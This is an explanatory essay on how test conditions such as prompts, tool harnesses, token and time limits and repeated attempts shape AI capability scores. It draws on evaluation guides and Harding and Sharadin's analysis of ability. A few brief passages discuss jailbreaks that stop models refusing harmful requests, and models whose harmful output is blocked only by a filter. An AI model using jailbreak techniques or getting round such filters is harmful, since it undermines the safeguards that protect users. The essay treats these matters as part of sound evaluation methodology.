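# How time limits and prompting affect what AI models are said to be able to do

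## What are the conditions of a capability test?

A capability test, or capability evaluation, gives an AI model a set of tasks and scores its responses to assess what it can do. Companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes run them to look for dangerous skills. Most of the models tested are large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of text. They can answer questions, write code and, with the right software, operate a computer. The people who run a test choose its conditions, such as how the questions are worded, whether the model can use a calculator or a search engine, and when the run stops. The score depends on these choices as well as on the model.

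The following example and its numbers are invented. A small firm's ledger for March has 600 entries, and the books do not balance because somebody entered one invoice twice, the second time with two digits swapped. The task is to name the faulty entry. An evaluator gives the ledger to one model and runs the test 20 times in each of three ways. In the first, the model must reply immediately with only an entry number, and it names the right entry once. In the second, it may write out its working at any length before answering, and it names the right entry 9 times. In the third, it can also run code, and it has a copy of the ledger as a file and an hour for each run. The model writes a short script that pairs up invoices by supplier and date, looks at the near-matches, and names the right entry 19 times.

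The question "Can the model find the error in the ledger?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the test conditions. Someone who had seen only the first result would say no, and someone who had seen only the third would say yes, though neither would have measured anything badly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes conditions in its definition of capabilities, which are the tasks that a person or a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Philosophers have their own accounts of whether the model had the ability all along and merely failed to show it in the first 20 runs. For practical purposes, any of the three scores would mislead a reader who did not know how the evaluator got it.

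### How a model arrives at an answer

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each about a short word or part of one. From this list of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the list. The model then repeats the computation on the longer list, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

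Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, take the model to be only the central step, the function from a list of tokens to a list of scores. They count everything else among the "background conditions", which evaluators would more likely call test conditions. This is a narrow definition, since few people who talk about a chatbot mean a function without its tokenizer, but it is useful because it separates what the claim is about from everything an evaluator could have set differently.

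The step from scores to probabilities already has a dial on it, the temperature $T$. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With only two candidate tokens, scoring 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 73% at $T=1$, 88% at $T=0.5$ and 62% at $T=2$. A sampling rule then determines which token the model picks. For example, the model may always pick the most likely token or draw at random from the few most likely. If the rule involves a random draw, the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, which is why the evaluator in the example ran each test 20 times.

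The prompt is the full input that the model works from, including any text added to a test item such as the ledger puzzle. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes most prompting strategies as templates into which the evaluator inserts each item. The template may include a few solved examples or an instruction to work step by step. Evaluators testing a commercial product may not see all the text the model receives. Harding and Sharadin point out that developers often insert their own instructions before the user's first message and filter inputs and outputs. For the same reason, Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which includes several models, a chat window, web access and other parts.

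A model computes each new token from the tokens before it, including those it has written, so its answer can draw on any working it writes out first. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that answered immediately said a sugar cube and gave a justification for each line. A system that reasoned first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Developers now train many models to reason this way without being asked, and evaluators can often choose how much reasoning to allow.

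On its own, though, a model only produces text. For it to run a script, another program has to find the script in the text, execute it, and add the result to the list of tokens. That program is called the scaffold, or harness. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that reads the model's action, calls the tools, formats what they return, and enforces the limits. A turn is one call to the model and the action that follows from it. A model that works this way over many turns is an agent. In the third version of the ledger test, the agent might open the file on its first turn, write the script on its second, and deal with an error message on its third.

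Scaffolds differ in ways that are easy to overlook. May and colleagues examine one of these, whether variables created by the agent's code are still available on the next turn. If they are not, the agent in the ledger test has to rebuild its table of paired invoices each time it needs it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists some larger choices: giving the agent a command line or internet access, having the software keep the best of several candidate answers, or having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. Elicitation is the search through all these settings for the ones under which a model performs best. It can also include fine-tuning, which is light further training on a small set of examples.

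### The limits on a run

Evaluators set limits on each run because agents get stuck on tasks they have no prospect of finishing, and a command can hang forever. There are several kinds of limit, though people often speak of "the budget" or "the time limit" as if there were only one of each. *Setting Limits*, UK AISI's guide to its evaluation software Inspect, covers most of the limits below. The cap on tool calls comes from May and colleagues, and the context limit from *Evaluation Methodology*, the testing notes of the model developer Liquid AI.

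| Limit | What it counts | What happens when a run reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per call | What the model writes in one reply | The reply breaks off, perhaps before the answer |
| Context limit | Prompt and output together | Generation stops |
| Output tokens per run | Everything the model writes, reasoning included | The run ends |
| Total tokens per run | Everything the model writes, plus everything it reads on each call | The run ends |
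| Turns | Calls to the model | The run ends |
| Tool calls per turn | Uses of a tool within one action | The harness halts the action partway |
| Money | Tokens multiplied by their price | The run ends |
| Time per step | Seconds that one command may take | The harness abandons that command |
| Wall-clock time per run | Elapsed time, waiting included | The run ends |
| Working time per run | Elapsed time, less most waiting | The run ends |
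| Attempts | Separate tries at the same task | The evaluator combines the results |

In Inspect, a run that reaches one of these limits ends early but does not count as an error. The scorer marks whatever the model has produced by then, and UK AISI warns that the mark is nearly always "incorrect". Suppose the agent in the ledger test has narrowed the search to two entries when the hour runs out. It scores zero, the same as if it had named a wrong entry in the first minute. When an agent serving as a tool for another agent reaches a limit, Inspect instead sends back a message saying so and the run continues, so the main agent can still use what it has. Evaluators also choose whether to tell the model about a limit in advance. The limit they state can differ from the one the software enforces, and whether a stated deadline changes how an agent works has to be tested by experiment.

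A run's total tokens can be more than ten times its output tokens. The model typically rereads the whole conversation on each turn, so the number of tokens it reads grows much faster than the number it writes. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens a turn. If we leave out the prompt and tool results, it passes 500,000 total tokens on its 32nd turn, having written only about 32,000. A limit of 500,000 *output* tokens would allow 500 turns. An evaluator using either limit could truthfully report "a budget of 500,000 tokens". Inspect also accepts limits on a mixture, such as all the output plus a tenth of the input, which come closer to what a run costs. If the limit is set in money, it allows a longer run when the provider cuts its prices.

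Wall-clock time depends on more than the model. The provider's servers may be too busy to accept requests, or the run may have to wait in a queue. Inspect's working limit excludes most of this waiting. One example in UK AISI's guide sets a working limit of ten minutes and a backstop of thirty minutes of wall-clock time, because the software can miss some of the work and let a run continue well past its working limit. The guide also limits each command to a few minutes so that one bad command cannot use up the whole run. An agent may therefore lose a slow but sound script to the command limit while most of the run's time remains.

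A model's score also depends on how the evaluator combines repeated attempts at the same prompt. On a test of 300 prompts, Liquid AI draw five separate answers to each and report the average over all 1,500. Another evaluator might count a prompt as solved if any of the five answers is right. If a model has a one-in-five chance on every try, independently of the others, the first method gives 20% and the second 67%. The second figure is useful only if whoever uses the model can pick out a correct answer from the five.

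### Capability, propensity and what users can do

A model may be able to do something but seldom do it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Risk aversion is a propensity, and so is a habit of talking at length about subjects one knows nothing about. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as the propensity to use one's capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

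Tests easily confuse capability with propensity. If the model in the ledger example replies with general bookkeeping advice, or declines because the entries contain people's names, it scores zero, but that score is little evidence of whether it could have found the invoice. Propensity tests can also measure capability by accident. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises propensity tests that conflate propensity with capability, or with the mechanisms that make a model refuse, when the situations in the test vary in difficulty. If the cautious choice in a test of risk-taking requires harder arithmetic, a model may appear reckless because it made arithmetic errors.

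The same test settings affect measurements of both capability and propensity. For example, an instruction at the top of the prompt can make a model more cautious, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* uses such instructions to shift a model along a scale. A claim about capability can rest on conditions that testers had to search for, but a claim about propensity needs conditions like those in which the model will work, since it is about what the model does there.

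A third question is what people can do with a model. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that "M is able to" do something from the claim that "U is able to" do it "using M", where M is a model and U a user. In their example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model cannot create it. A bookkeeper could take the model that failed the first ledger test, feed it one page at a time, check each suspicion against the paper invoices, and find the error. Users may also be able to do less than a test score suggests. A score of 19 out of 20 with a code tool doesn't show what a bookkeeper can do with the model in a chat window that has no code tool.

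In uplift studies, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and without it, for instance with only an internet search. This makes the participants part of the test's conditions. UK AISI note that malicious users vary widely in their skill at drawing out a model's abilities, their knowledge of the subject, and the computing power they can pay for.

### Two ways to be wrong

In safety tests, evaluators most fear missing a capability. For example, an evaluator might ask a model for help with a cyberattack under something like the first ledger condition, see it fail, and report that the model cannot do it. After the developer releases the model, someone outside adds a code tool and a better prompt, and the model succeeds. The evaluator's mistake is usually called under-elicitation, which means that the model scored lower than it could have because the test conditions were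 poor. Outsiders also have more time, since a test before release has an end date and people can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

The opposite error is to credit a model with an ability that it will not show in use. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, describes both errors and attributes the second to elicitation that overfits. An evaluator who keeps revising a prompt against the same 50 questions may end up with one that works only on those questions. Even without overfitting, a score can mislead if it depends on conditions that users will not have. A firm that buys a ledger-checker because of the 19 out of 20 score cannot expect the same result if it runs the model with a thirty-second limit and no code tool. A safety test can also overstate what a model can do,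 and a developer may then restrict a useful model over a danger that nobody could have brought about.

More generous conditions reduce the first error and can add to the second, so no single setting serves every purpose. NAAIMES therefore say that how far to standardise depends on the evaluator's aim. They want the scoring to stay the same for every model, but they allow the prompt and settings to differ when the aim is to learn the most that each model can do. To predict performance in a particular product, they ask for conditions close to that product's. A regulator who wants to know the worst that anyone could do with the ledger model should start from the third condition and probably go beyond it, while the bookkeeper should test the model in the chat window.

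## Does a model have a capability it shows only under some conditions?

The same ledger model named the faulty entry once in 20 runs under the first set of conditions and 19 times under the third. One view is that the model could find the error all along, but the first test didn't show it. Another is that there are only the results of two kinds of test, and no further fact about what the model could do all along. Linguists and philosophers were debating the same question about people long before it was raised about models.

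### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they do with that knowledge on a particular occasion. For example, the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical and means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died, but readers often get it wrong. In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir (2023) gives the standard explanation that people know how such nesting works but run short of working memory as they read. His evidence is that the difficulty varies with noise and sleep, and that people who fail at first often succeed with more time.

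Katzir thinks language models have no such gap between what they know and what they do. In his view, a model misreads a nested sentence because its knowledge is faulty, so more time doesn't help. He illustrates this with GPT-3.5, the weaker of the two OpenAI models he used. He asked it what the mouse did and what the cat did in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". It replied that nobody could tell, because the sentence was ambiguous. When he told it to think a bit longer, it gave the same answer. His more recent lecture slides, *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation* (Katzir, 2026), also say that models' "errors are competence errors".

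The exchange is weak evidence that time doesn't help. A person told to "think longer" can spend another minute on the sentence before speaking, but a model like GPT-3.5 does more computing only by writing more. Its second reply was two sentences long and contained no working. Katzir had asked it for more thought without giving it a way to do that. He describes his exchanges as illustrations of a systematic point, so the general claim has to be judged on other evidence.

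In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite knowing the material because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers are quick to suspect models of the equivalent of cheating but seldom ask whether a model failed for a reason unrelated to the capability being tested.

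One reason a model may show a capability only under some conditions is that some tests demand something extra. In a study described by Millière and Rathkopf, Hu and Frank showed models the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was better English. They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. Models often did better on the probability comparison, because answering a question about grammar is a further task on top of keeping track of grammar. Lampinen returned to deeply nested sentences, which are closely related to the ones Katzir chose and on which earlier models had done worse than people. When he put a few examples in the prompt, in place of the training the human subjects had received, the models did as well as people or better.

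A model can also fail because it gets too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in which allowing a model more "thinking" tokens raised its scores on difficult mathematics and science questions. They also cite a model built by Geiping and colleagues that can compute for longer without writing any extra text. It repeats an internal computation as many times as the user chooses before it produces a word. In one test sentence, somebody who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. The model favours "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

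The third obstacle is interference inside the network. Nanda and colleagues trained small models on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The models formed a general method, but answers memorised earlier in training interfered with it until a later stage of training removed them.

The results on thinking budgets refute the claim that more time never helps a model. With the same weights and the same question, a longer chain of thought can turn a failure into a success. A defender of Katzir might reply that the network does a fixed amount of work for each token, and that what improves with more tokens is a larger process made of many such rounds. That position is consistent, but it makes the dispute about what counts as the model. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, treat this as an open question about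 the unit of analysis. They mention the cooperative card game Hanabi, where models coordinated badly until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking, so the capacity belonged to the whole system rather than the bare model. Katzir is also mainly arguing against the idea that language models are good theories of how *people* process language, and he could be right about that even though models sometimes fail for lack of computation.

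Deciding which demands are extra is harder. Lewis and Mitchell gave models puzzles of the form "ABC goes to ABE, so what does MNO go to?", but with the alphabet in a scrambled order. Scores dropped, and they concluded that the models lacked a general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a code tool. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. But whether it is independent depends on how the evaluator describes the capacity. Keeping track of 600 entries is auxiliary if the evaluator wants to know whether the ledger model can recognise a duplicated invoice, but it is most of the job of auditing a ledger. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model to find out which mechanism failed,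 but that would not settle whether the mechanism is part of the capability.

### Kevin and the vases

Harding and Sharadin adopt the distinction between competence and performance and try to turn it into a definition an evaluator could apply. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, an evaluator needs some vases, which serve as the queries, and a rule for marking his answers. The evaluator also has to set the background conditions: how good the light is, whether Kevin may pick up a vase and feel the glaze, and how long he may look at each one.

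One vase is not enough to test Kevin, since he might guess right. Harding and Sharadin make the same point about models with an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could, with some tiny probability, give any answer that a real model has ever given, but hardly anybody would say that it can therefore do everything any model can do. So an ability requires reliable success over a range of queries. How reliable depends on the case. For producing hate speech, for example, a single success may be enough to cause concern.

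Kevin might also fail because he is distracted or the room is dark, and his ability doesn't vanish when somebody dims the lights. The evaluator should therefore not insist on success in any one set of conditions. These two points together give what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, which they take to be the working assumption of most people in machine learning:

> A model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does the task across the queries.

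By this definition, the ledger model can find the error if 19 out of 20 is reliable enough and the model does as well on other ledgers. Its failures in the first condition don't show that it lacks the capability.

Harding and Sharadin think the definition is too broad. Suppose Kevin sorts every vase correctly because he has memorised the labels, or because he is sorting them by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. In both cases he succeeds reliably but still can't detect forgeries. They would grant him the ability, though, if no vase anywhere could distinguish his shortcut from the real skill. McCoy and colleagues found a similar problem with BERT, an early language model from Google, on tests of whether one statement follows from another. BERT did well largely by using shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the two statements shared enough words. Its scores fell on new items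 where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

Prompts make the problem worse. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from queries to inputs. One such function adds the correct answer to the prompt, with an instruction to repeat it. Any model that can copy would then reliably succeed at every task with a known answer.

### Trying, and how to test for it

Harding and Sharadin revise the definition by borrowing from an old philosophical idea, the conditional analysis of ability, on which a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. The revised definition still requires some set of background conditions, but now a conditional must hold reliably in them: *if* the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task, *then* the model succeeds at the task. They call a model that meets the "if" part "trying" for short, and say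 it doesn't matter whether the word is really deserved.

To apply this, the evaluator needs a way to tell whether an output was directed at the task. Harding and Sharadin propose changing the input and observing the output. If the model is trying to do the task, its output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a model has answered "57" when asked what 23 + 34 is.

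| What the prompt asks for | If 24 replaces 23 | If "plus" replaces "+" | Directed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of 23 and 34 | 57 becomes 58 | Still 57 | Yes |
| 57, whatever the question, followed by the sum | Still 57 | Still 57 | No, since the numbers make no difference |
| A random number from 50 to 60, followed by the sum | Probably changes | Probably changes | No, since wording that shouldn't matter makes a difference |

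The third row has eleven numbers to choose from, so the model has a one-in-eleven chance of giving 57 again after a change of wording. With three changes of wording, the chance that it gives 57 every time is below one in a thousand.

The test deliberately allows a model to pass while getting the sum wrong, because people can try and fail. But a model that misread the plus sign and multiplied would also pass. It would answer 782 for 23 + 34, 816 when 24 replaced 23, and 782 again after a harmless change of wording. To catch it, the evaluator could replace 23 + 34 with 22 + 35, which leaves the sum at 57 but changes the product to 770. An adding model's answer should not change here, so a "relevant" change has to mean one that alters the right answer. More generally, Harding and Sharadin say the evaluator must look for inputs on which the rival explanations predict different answers. They also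 accept that the test has limits. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, and nobody knows exactly how much rewording rules out a memorised answer. Where behaviour doesn't settle which explanation is right, they suggest examining the model's internal states.

The definition and the test lead to a protocol with five steps:

1. Fix what counts as doing the task and produce many queries.
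2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Run every query through the model and collect the outputs.
4. Discard the outputs that are not directed at the task, using a test chosen in advance.
5. If there is a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the queries that remain, conclude that it has the ability. If there is none, conclude that it doesn't.

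Suppose an evaluator gives the ledger model 100 different ledgers in a chat window. It replies to 40 of them with general advice about bookkeeping, attempts the other 60, and gets 54 right. Its ordinary score is 54%. The protocol excludes the 40 replies that gave general advice, so the score becomes 54 out of 60, or 90%. This separates what the model can do from what it tends to do, which is the most useful part of the account. Harding and Sharadin also use this distinction to sort elicitation methods by whether they make a model try more often or succeed more often when it tries.

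However, step 4 can make a model look better than it is. Suppose the 40 ledgers were the longest ones, and the model named an entry at random on each of them. Random answers change when the wording does, so the evaluator would discard them, and the score would still be 90% even though it left out the model's worst failures. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, and the example shows why an evaluator should report how many outputs were discarded at step 4, and which ones.

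### Generic and deployment-specific capability

The definition so far covers what Harding and Sharadin call a generic ability. People who use a model often care more narrowly about whether it has the ability where it will be deployed. To test this deployment-specific ability, the evaluator uses queries like those the model will receive there, holds fixed whatever the user can't change, and varies the input only in ways that could occur in practice. For a chatbot on a website, usually only the prompt can vary.

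A model can have the generic ability without the specific one. Harding and Sharadin imagine a company that adds a perfect content filter to stop its model whenever it is about to produce a certain kind of harmful text. The model and filter together can't produce the text, but the model still can, because it would do so under some conditions without the filter. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, discusses a human parallel, an excellent swimmer tied to a chair who watches a child drown. In one sense he can swim, but in another he can't save the child. If the company tells a regulator that "the AI cannot produce this", the statement is true of the product but false of the model inside it, which will matter if anyone runs the model without the filter.

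Conversely, Kevin could do his job for an auctioneer without being able to detect forgeries in general, if the auctioneer showed him only vases he had already memorised. Similarly, a model that had memorised the answers to every question its users will ever ask could answer them all without having the general capability.

### Conditions without a price

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires that suitable conditions exist. It says nothing about what they cost. Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 tries, that each try takes ten minutes of computing, and that a program can check whether an answer is right. If each try has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

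$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each try has a probability $p = 0.0001$ of solving the problem, a model needs about 46,000 tries for a 99% chance of success, which would take 320 days at ten minutes per try, one after another. "Keep trying until the checker accepts an answer" is a set of background conditions. The model is reliable under them, and its outputs are directed at the task, so it is able to solve the problem in exactly the same sense as a model that solves it in ten minutes on the first attempt.

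The demand for reliability doesn't help here. It concerns how evenly success is spread over the queries *once the conditions are in place*, and enough repetition can make almost anything reliable, even UNIFORM. If UNIFORM's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, a checker that knows the right answer will find it among 230,000 random draws 99% of the time. The answer the checker picks even passes the perturbation test, since it changes when the sum changes but not when only the wording does. Harding and Sharadin can still exclude UNIFORM by applying the test to its individual outputs, which don't depend on the question, and by adding that the checker did the arithmetic. That is a good answer, but it relies on the clause about trying and on where they draw the boundary of the model. It doesn't exclude the model that needs 320 days, because that model is working on the problem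 every time.

Much the same is true of a prompt that nobody would find. If the prompt works because it contains the answer, the clause about trying rules it out. If it is a strange string of characters that happens to make the model work properly, the model has the ability, even if someone would have to test billions of other strings first. The deployment-specific version considers only prompts that users could send, but a user could, in principle, type any string. Harding and Sharadin come close to accounting for how difficult a condition is to meet when they suggest that the amount of computing needed to bring out a capability by fine-tuning might measure how hard it is to elicit. They leave the idea for later work.

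Only one person has to find a prompt, and only once. Anyone can then copy it, so a prompt that is almost impossible to find may still be a serious matter in a safety test. In the other example, everyone who wants an answer needs the 320 days every time. Saying only that a model "can" do something leaves out this difference.

### Objections to the conditional analysis

Besides ruling out lucky or memorised answers, the clause about trying helps distinguish what someone can do from what she might happen to do. In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) describe a small child called Susie, who hardly ever hits the dartboard but announces that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. She might hit it, but her claim doesn't seem clearly true. She might also say aloud "The world is everything that is the case", and although that is perhaps no likelier, she plainly *can* say it.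 The two cases differ in what would happen if she tried. Harding and Sharadin's orthodox analysis would already exclude Susie's bullseye because it requires reliability, but the example explains why philosophers have wanted to include trying in an account of ability.

They have also found many problems with it. Kittle traces many of the early counterexamples to a 1956 lecture by J. L. Austin. For instance, a person may choose to do something she is able to do and still fail on that occasion. Requiring reliability rather than success every time can account for such cases. By that standard, the ledger model can have the ability despite missing one time in 20, just as an expert can despite an off day.

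A harder case comes from Keith Lehrer. In Kittle's retelling, Larry is offered a bowl of red sweets, to which he has a pathological aversion. He would succeed if he tried to take one, since there is nothing wrong with his arm. But his aversion prevents him from trying, so it seems that he can't take one. Harding and Sharadin recognise that models raise the same difficulty. Suppose a developer trains a model so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt can get it to try to produce any. The training seems to have removed the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. In the weakest logical sense of "if", that conditional is true of any model that never tries, including one that produces only blank lines. The protocol is safer than the definition here, because no outputs would remain after step 4 and the evaluator would have nothing to count.

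The other standard case is a dancer who dances well when she isn't trying to, but gets nervous and flails about as soon as she tries. She seems able to dance, yet the conditional is false of her.

Harding and Sharadin offer a fix from Mandelkern and colleagues. A person can dance if there is *some* action practically available to her such that, if she tried it, she would typically end up dancing. That action need not be dancing itself, and might just be following the music. Larry can't take a sweet, because trying to take one is not available to him. For a model that produces only text, Harding and Sharadin propose that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely, in the given conditions, to write something that counts as doing it.

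Kittle argues that the repair fails for people. Mandelkern and colleagues count an action as available, roughly, if the person could reasonably decide in favour of it. But Larry might not know about his aversion, so he could decide, after deliberating, to take a sweet and still be unable to try. Kittle's deeper objection is that trying to do something is already a way of acting, so asking whether Larry can try raises the original question about ability again. A condition that answered it properly would itself be a theory of ability, and the conditional would be unnecessary.

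Harding and Sharadin avoid the circularity by defining trying through a test on outputs and availability through a probability, without referring to what the model *can* do. The second half of Kittle's complaint still has some merit. As the formula for temperature showed, ordinary sampling gives every token a probability above zero, so no text is completely unavailable and availability is a matter of degree. The evaluator then has two numbers for each set of conditions, one for how often the model tries and one for how often it succeeds when it tries. In the example with 100 ledgers, these were 60% and 90%, and multiplying them gives the 54% success rate that a user would see. If the evaluator reports both numbers and the conditions, it isn't obvious what more we learn from calling the model "able".

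### Naming the conditions

That suggests making the conditions part of the claim instead of asking for a yes or no. Kittle's examples show that ordinary language already allows this. In one, Dina's abilities to drive a minibus, to drive one along narrow, icy roads, and to do that one-handed are all separate. In another, Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Each of them can memorise a pack, but no set of normal conditions lets both do it. At a heavy metal concert, only the claim about Mary holds. Kittle is arguing against the idea that a general ability always refers to some standard set of normal conditions. His point also applies to two models that work best with different prompts.

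For a model and a kind of task, let $s(c,b)$ be the share of tasks that the model solves under protocol $c$, which covers the prompt, tools, scaffold, sampling and scoring, with budget $b$ in tokens, time or money. With the protocol fixed, this is the model's success curve. "The model can do the task" then becomes short for a statement with three blanks in it. Somebody has to specify which protocols are allowed (call the set $C$), the budget, and the success rate $r$ that counts as reliable. The statement is true if

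$$s(c,b) \ge r \quad \text{for at least one } c \text{ in } C$$

The orthodox analysis is the special case in which $C$ contains every possible protocol and $b$ has no limit. A deployment-specific claim uses a smaller $C$. The model that needed 320 days meets the condition if $b$ is a year and fails it if $b$ is an hour, and we don't have to decide which result is the truth about what it can do. The function also preserves information that a yes-or-no answer would lose. If one model solves 30% of the tasks on a small budget and 40% on a large one, while another goes from 10% to 80%, neither is more capable in general, but a reader with both curves can compare the models at a given budget without needing an overall ranking.

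For most practical claims, this way of speaking is the better default. A buyer can fill in the blanks with the tools and money the firm has. Two evaluators who disagree may find that they filled them in differently. It suits negative results especially well, because an evaluator can know that a model "did not succeed under these protocols at this budget". In step 5 of Harding and Sharadin's protocol, by contrast, the evaluator uses results from several sets of conditions to reach a verdict about all conditions.

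But the function can't replace the other views. A curve shows a memorised answer and a real solution as the same success, so an evaluator still needs something like the perturbation test to decide which successes to count. Evaluators also can't list every condition, so they report the ones that seem likely to matter, and that judgement already depends on some idea of how the model works.

For certain warnings, it is also right to say simply that a model "can" do something, without stating how much effort it takes. If researchers find one easy-to-use prompt that makes a model give usable instructions for a weapon, a government needs to know that the model can do this, and an average that included a hundred failed prompts would obscure it. A developer who asks whether training removed a skill or only made the model decline is similarly asking whether any conditions would bring the skill back.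 Even in these cases, the size of the search and the cost of each run help to show how many people could repeat the result.

Competence is the more useful notion for explaining a failure. Suppose an evaluator reads the ledger runs and finds that the model, working without tools, kept losing track of which invoices it had already compared. She can predict that a file for notes would help, and that it would help with stock lists and guest lists too, which she could not have predicted from the ledger scores alone.

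## When does a prompt reveal a capability, and when does it supply one?

Giving the ledger model a file for notes would raise its score without telling it anything about ledgers. Telling it that the error is among one supplier's invoices would also raise the score, but the evaluator would then have done most of the searching. Most of the help evaluators give falls between these two examples, so evaluators have to judge how much of a success to credit to the model.

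### Examples and step-by-step working

Brown and colleagues (2020), who introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, put a few solved examples before each question, a method called few-shot prompting. Wei and colleagues (2022) included the working in those examples so that the model would write out its working before answering, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Kojima and colleagues (2022) prompted models to do this without examples by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step". Both methods raised scores on so many tasks that, as Harding and Sharadin note, evaluators came to use them everywhere.

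Harding and Sharadin think few-shot examples mainly get the model to attempt the right task. A model trained only to continue text may respond to a film review by writing another review, but if it first sees three reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", it is more likely to label the new one. They think chain of thought makes the model more likely to succeed when it attempts the task, without changing which task it attempts.

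The two numbers from the example with 100 ledgers, how often a model tries and how often it succeeds when it tries, can show which kind of help a prompt gave. Suppose a model sees 100 reviews without examples, gives a verdict on 40, and gets 36 right. With examples, it gives a verdict on all 100 and gets 90 right. Its score rises from 36% to 90%, but 90% of its verdicts were right both times, so the examples probably didn't teach it to judge reviews. If it had given 100 verdicts both times and gone from 50 right to 90, the examples would have done more than make the task clear.

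The same distinction applies to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it normally refuses. Harding and Sharadin discuss work by Zou and colleagues, who count a jailbreak as successful if the model makes a "reasonable attempt" at the harmful request. A 90% success rate on this measure shows that the model has mostly stopped refusing, but the instructions it gives may still not work.

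The division between the two methods isn't strict. Harding and Sharadin say that examples, "amongst other things", get the model to try. Examples can also demonstrate a method, as the ones with written-out working did. Kojima's sentence is better evidence about the models because it contains nothing about any particular problem, so any reasoning that followed came from the model. Success with a misleading or incoherent prompt is also informative, because the model can't have taken the solution from the prompt. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) cites several studies in which models sometimes succeeded with such prompts.

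Many current models already reason step by step without being asked, so telling them to is less likely to produce a large gain. Evaluators can instead change the model's reasoning effort setting. But in one prominent recent test, this setting mattered less than whether the scaffold let the model keep its reasoning from one turn to the next.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score measures how efficiently a model plays relative to a human baseline, not just the share of games it solves. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

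In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The lower score came from the Standard harness of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. This harness gives models from every company the same plain interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which uses features that the model's developer built for managing long conversations. With Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

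The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. The full results allow a fairer comparison, with the cost of each set of runs in brackets:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
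| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |

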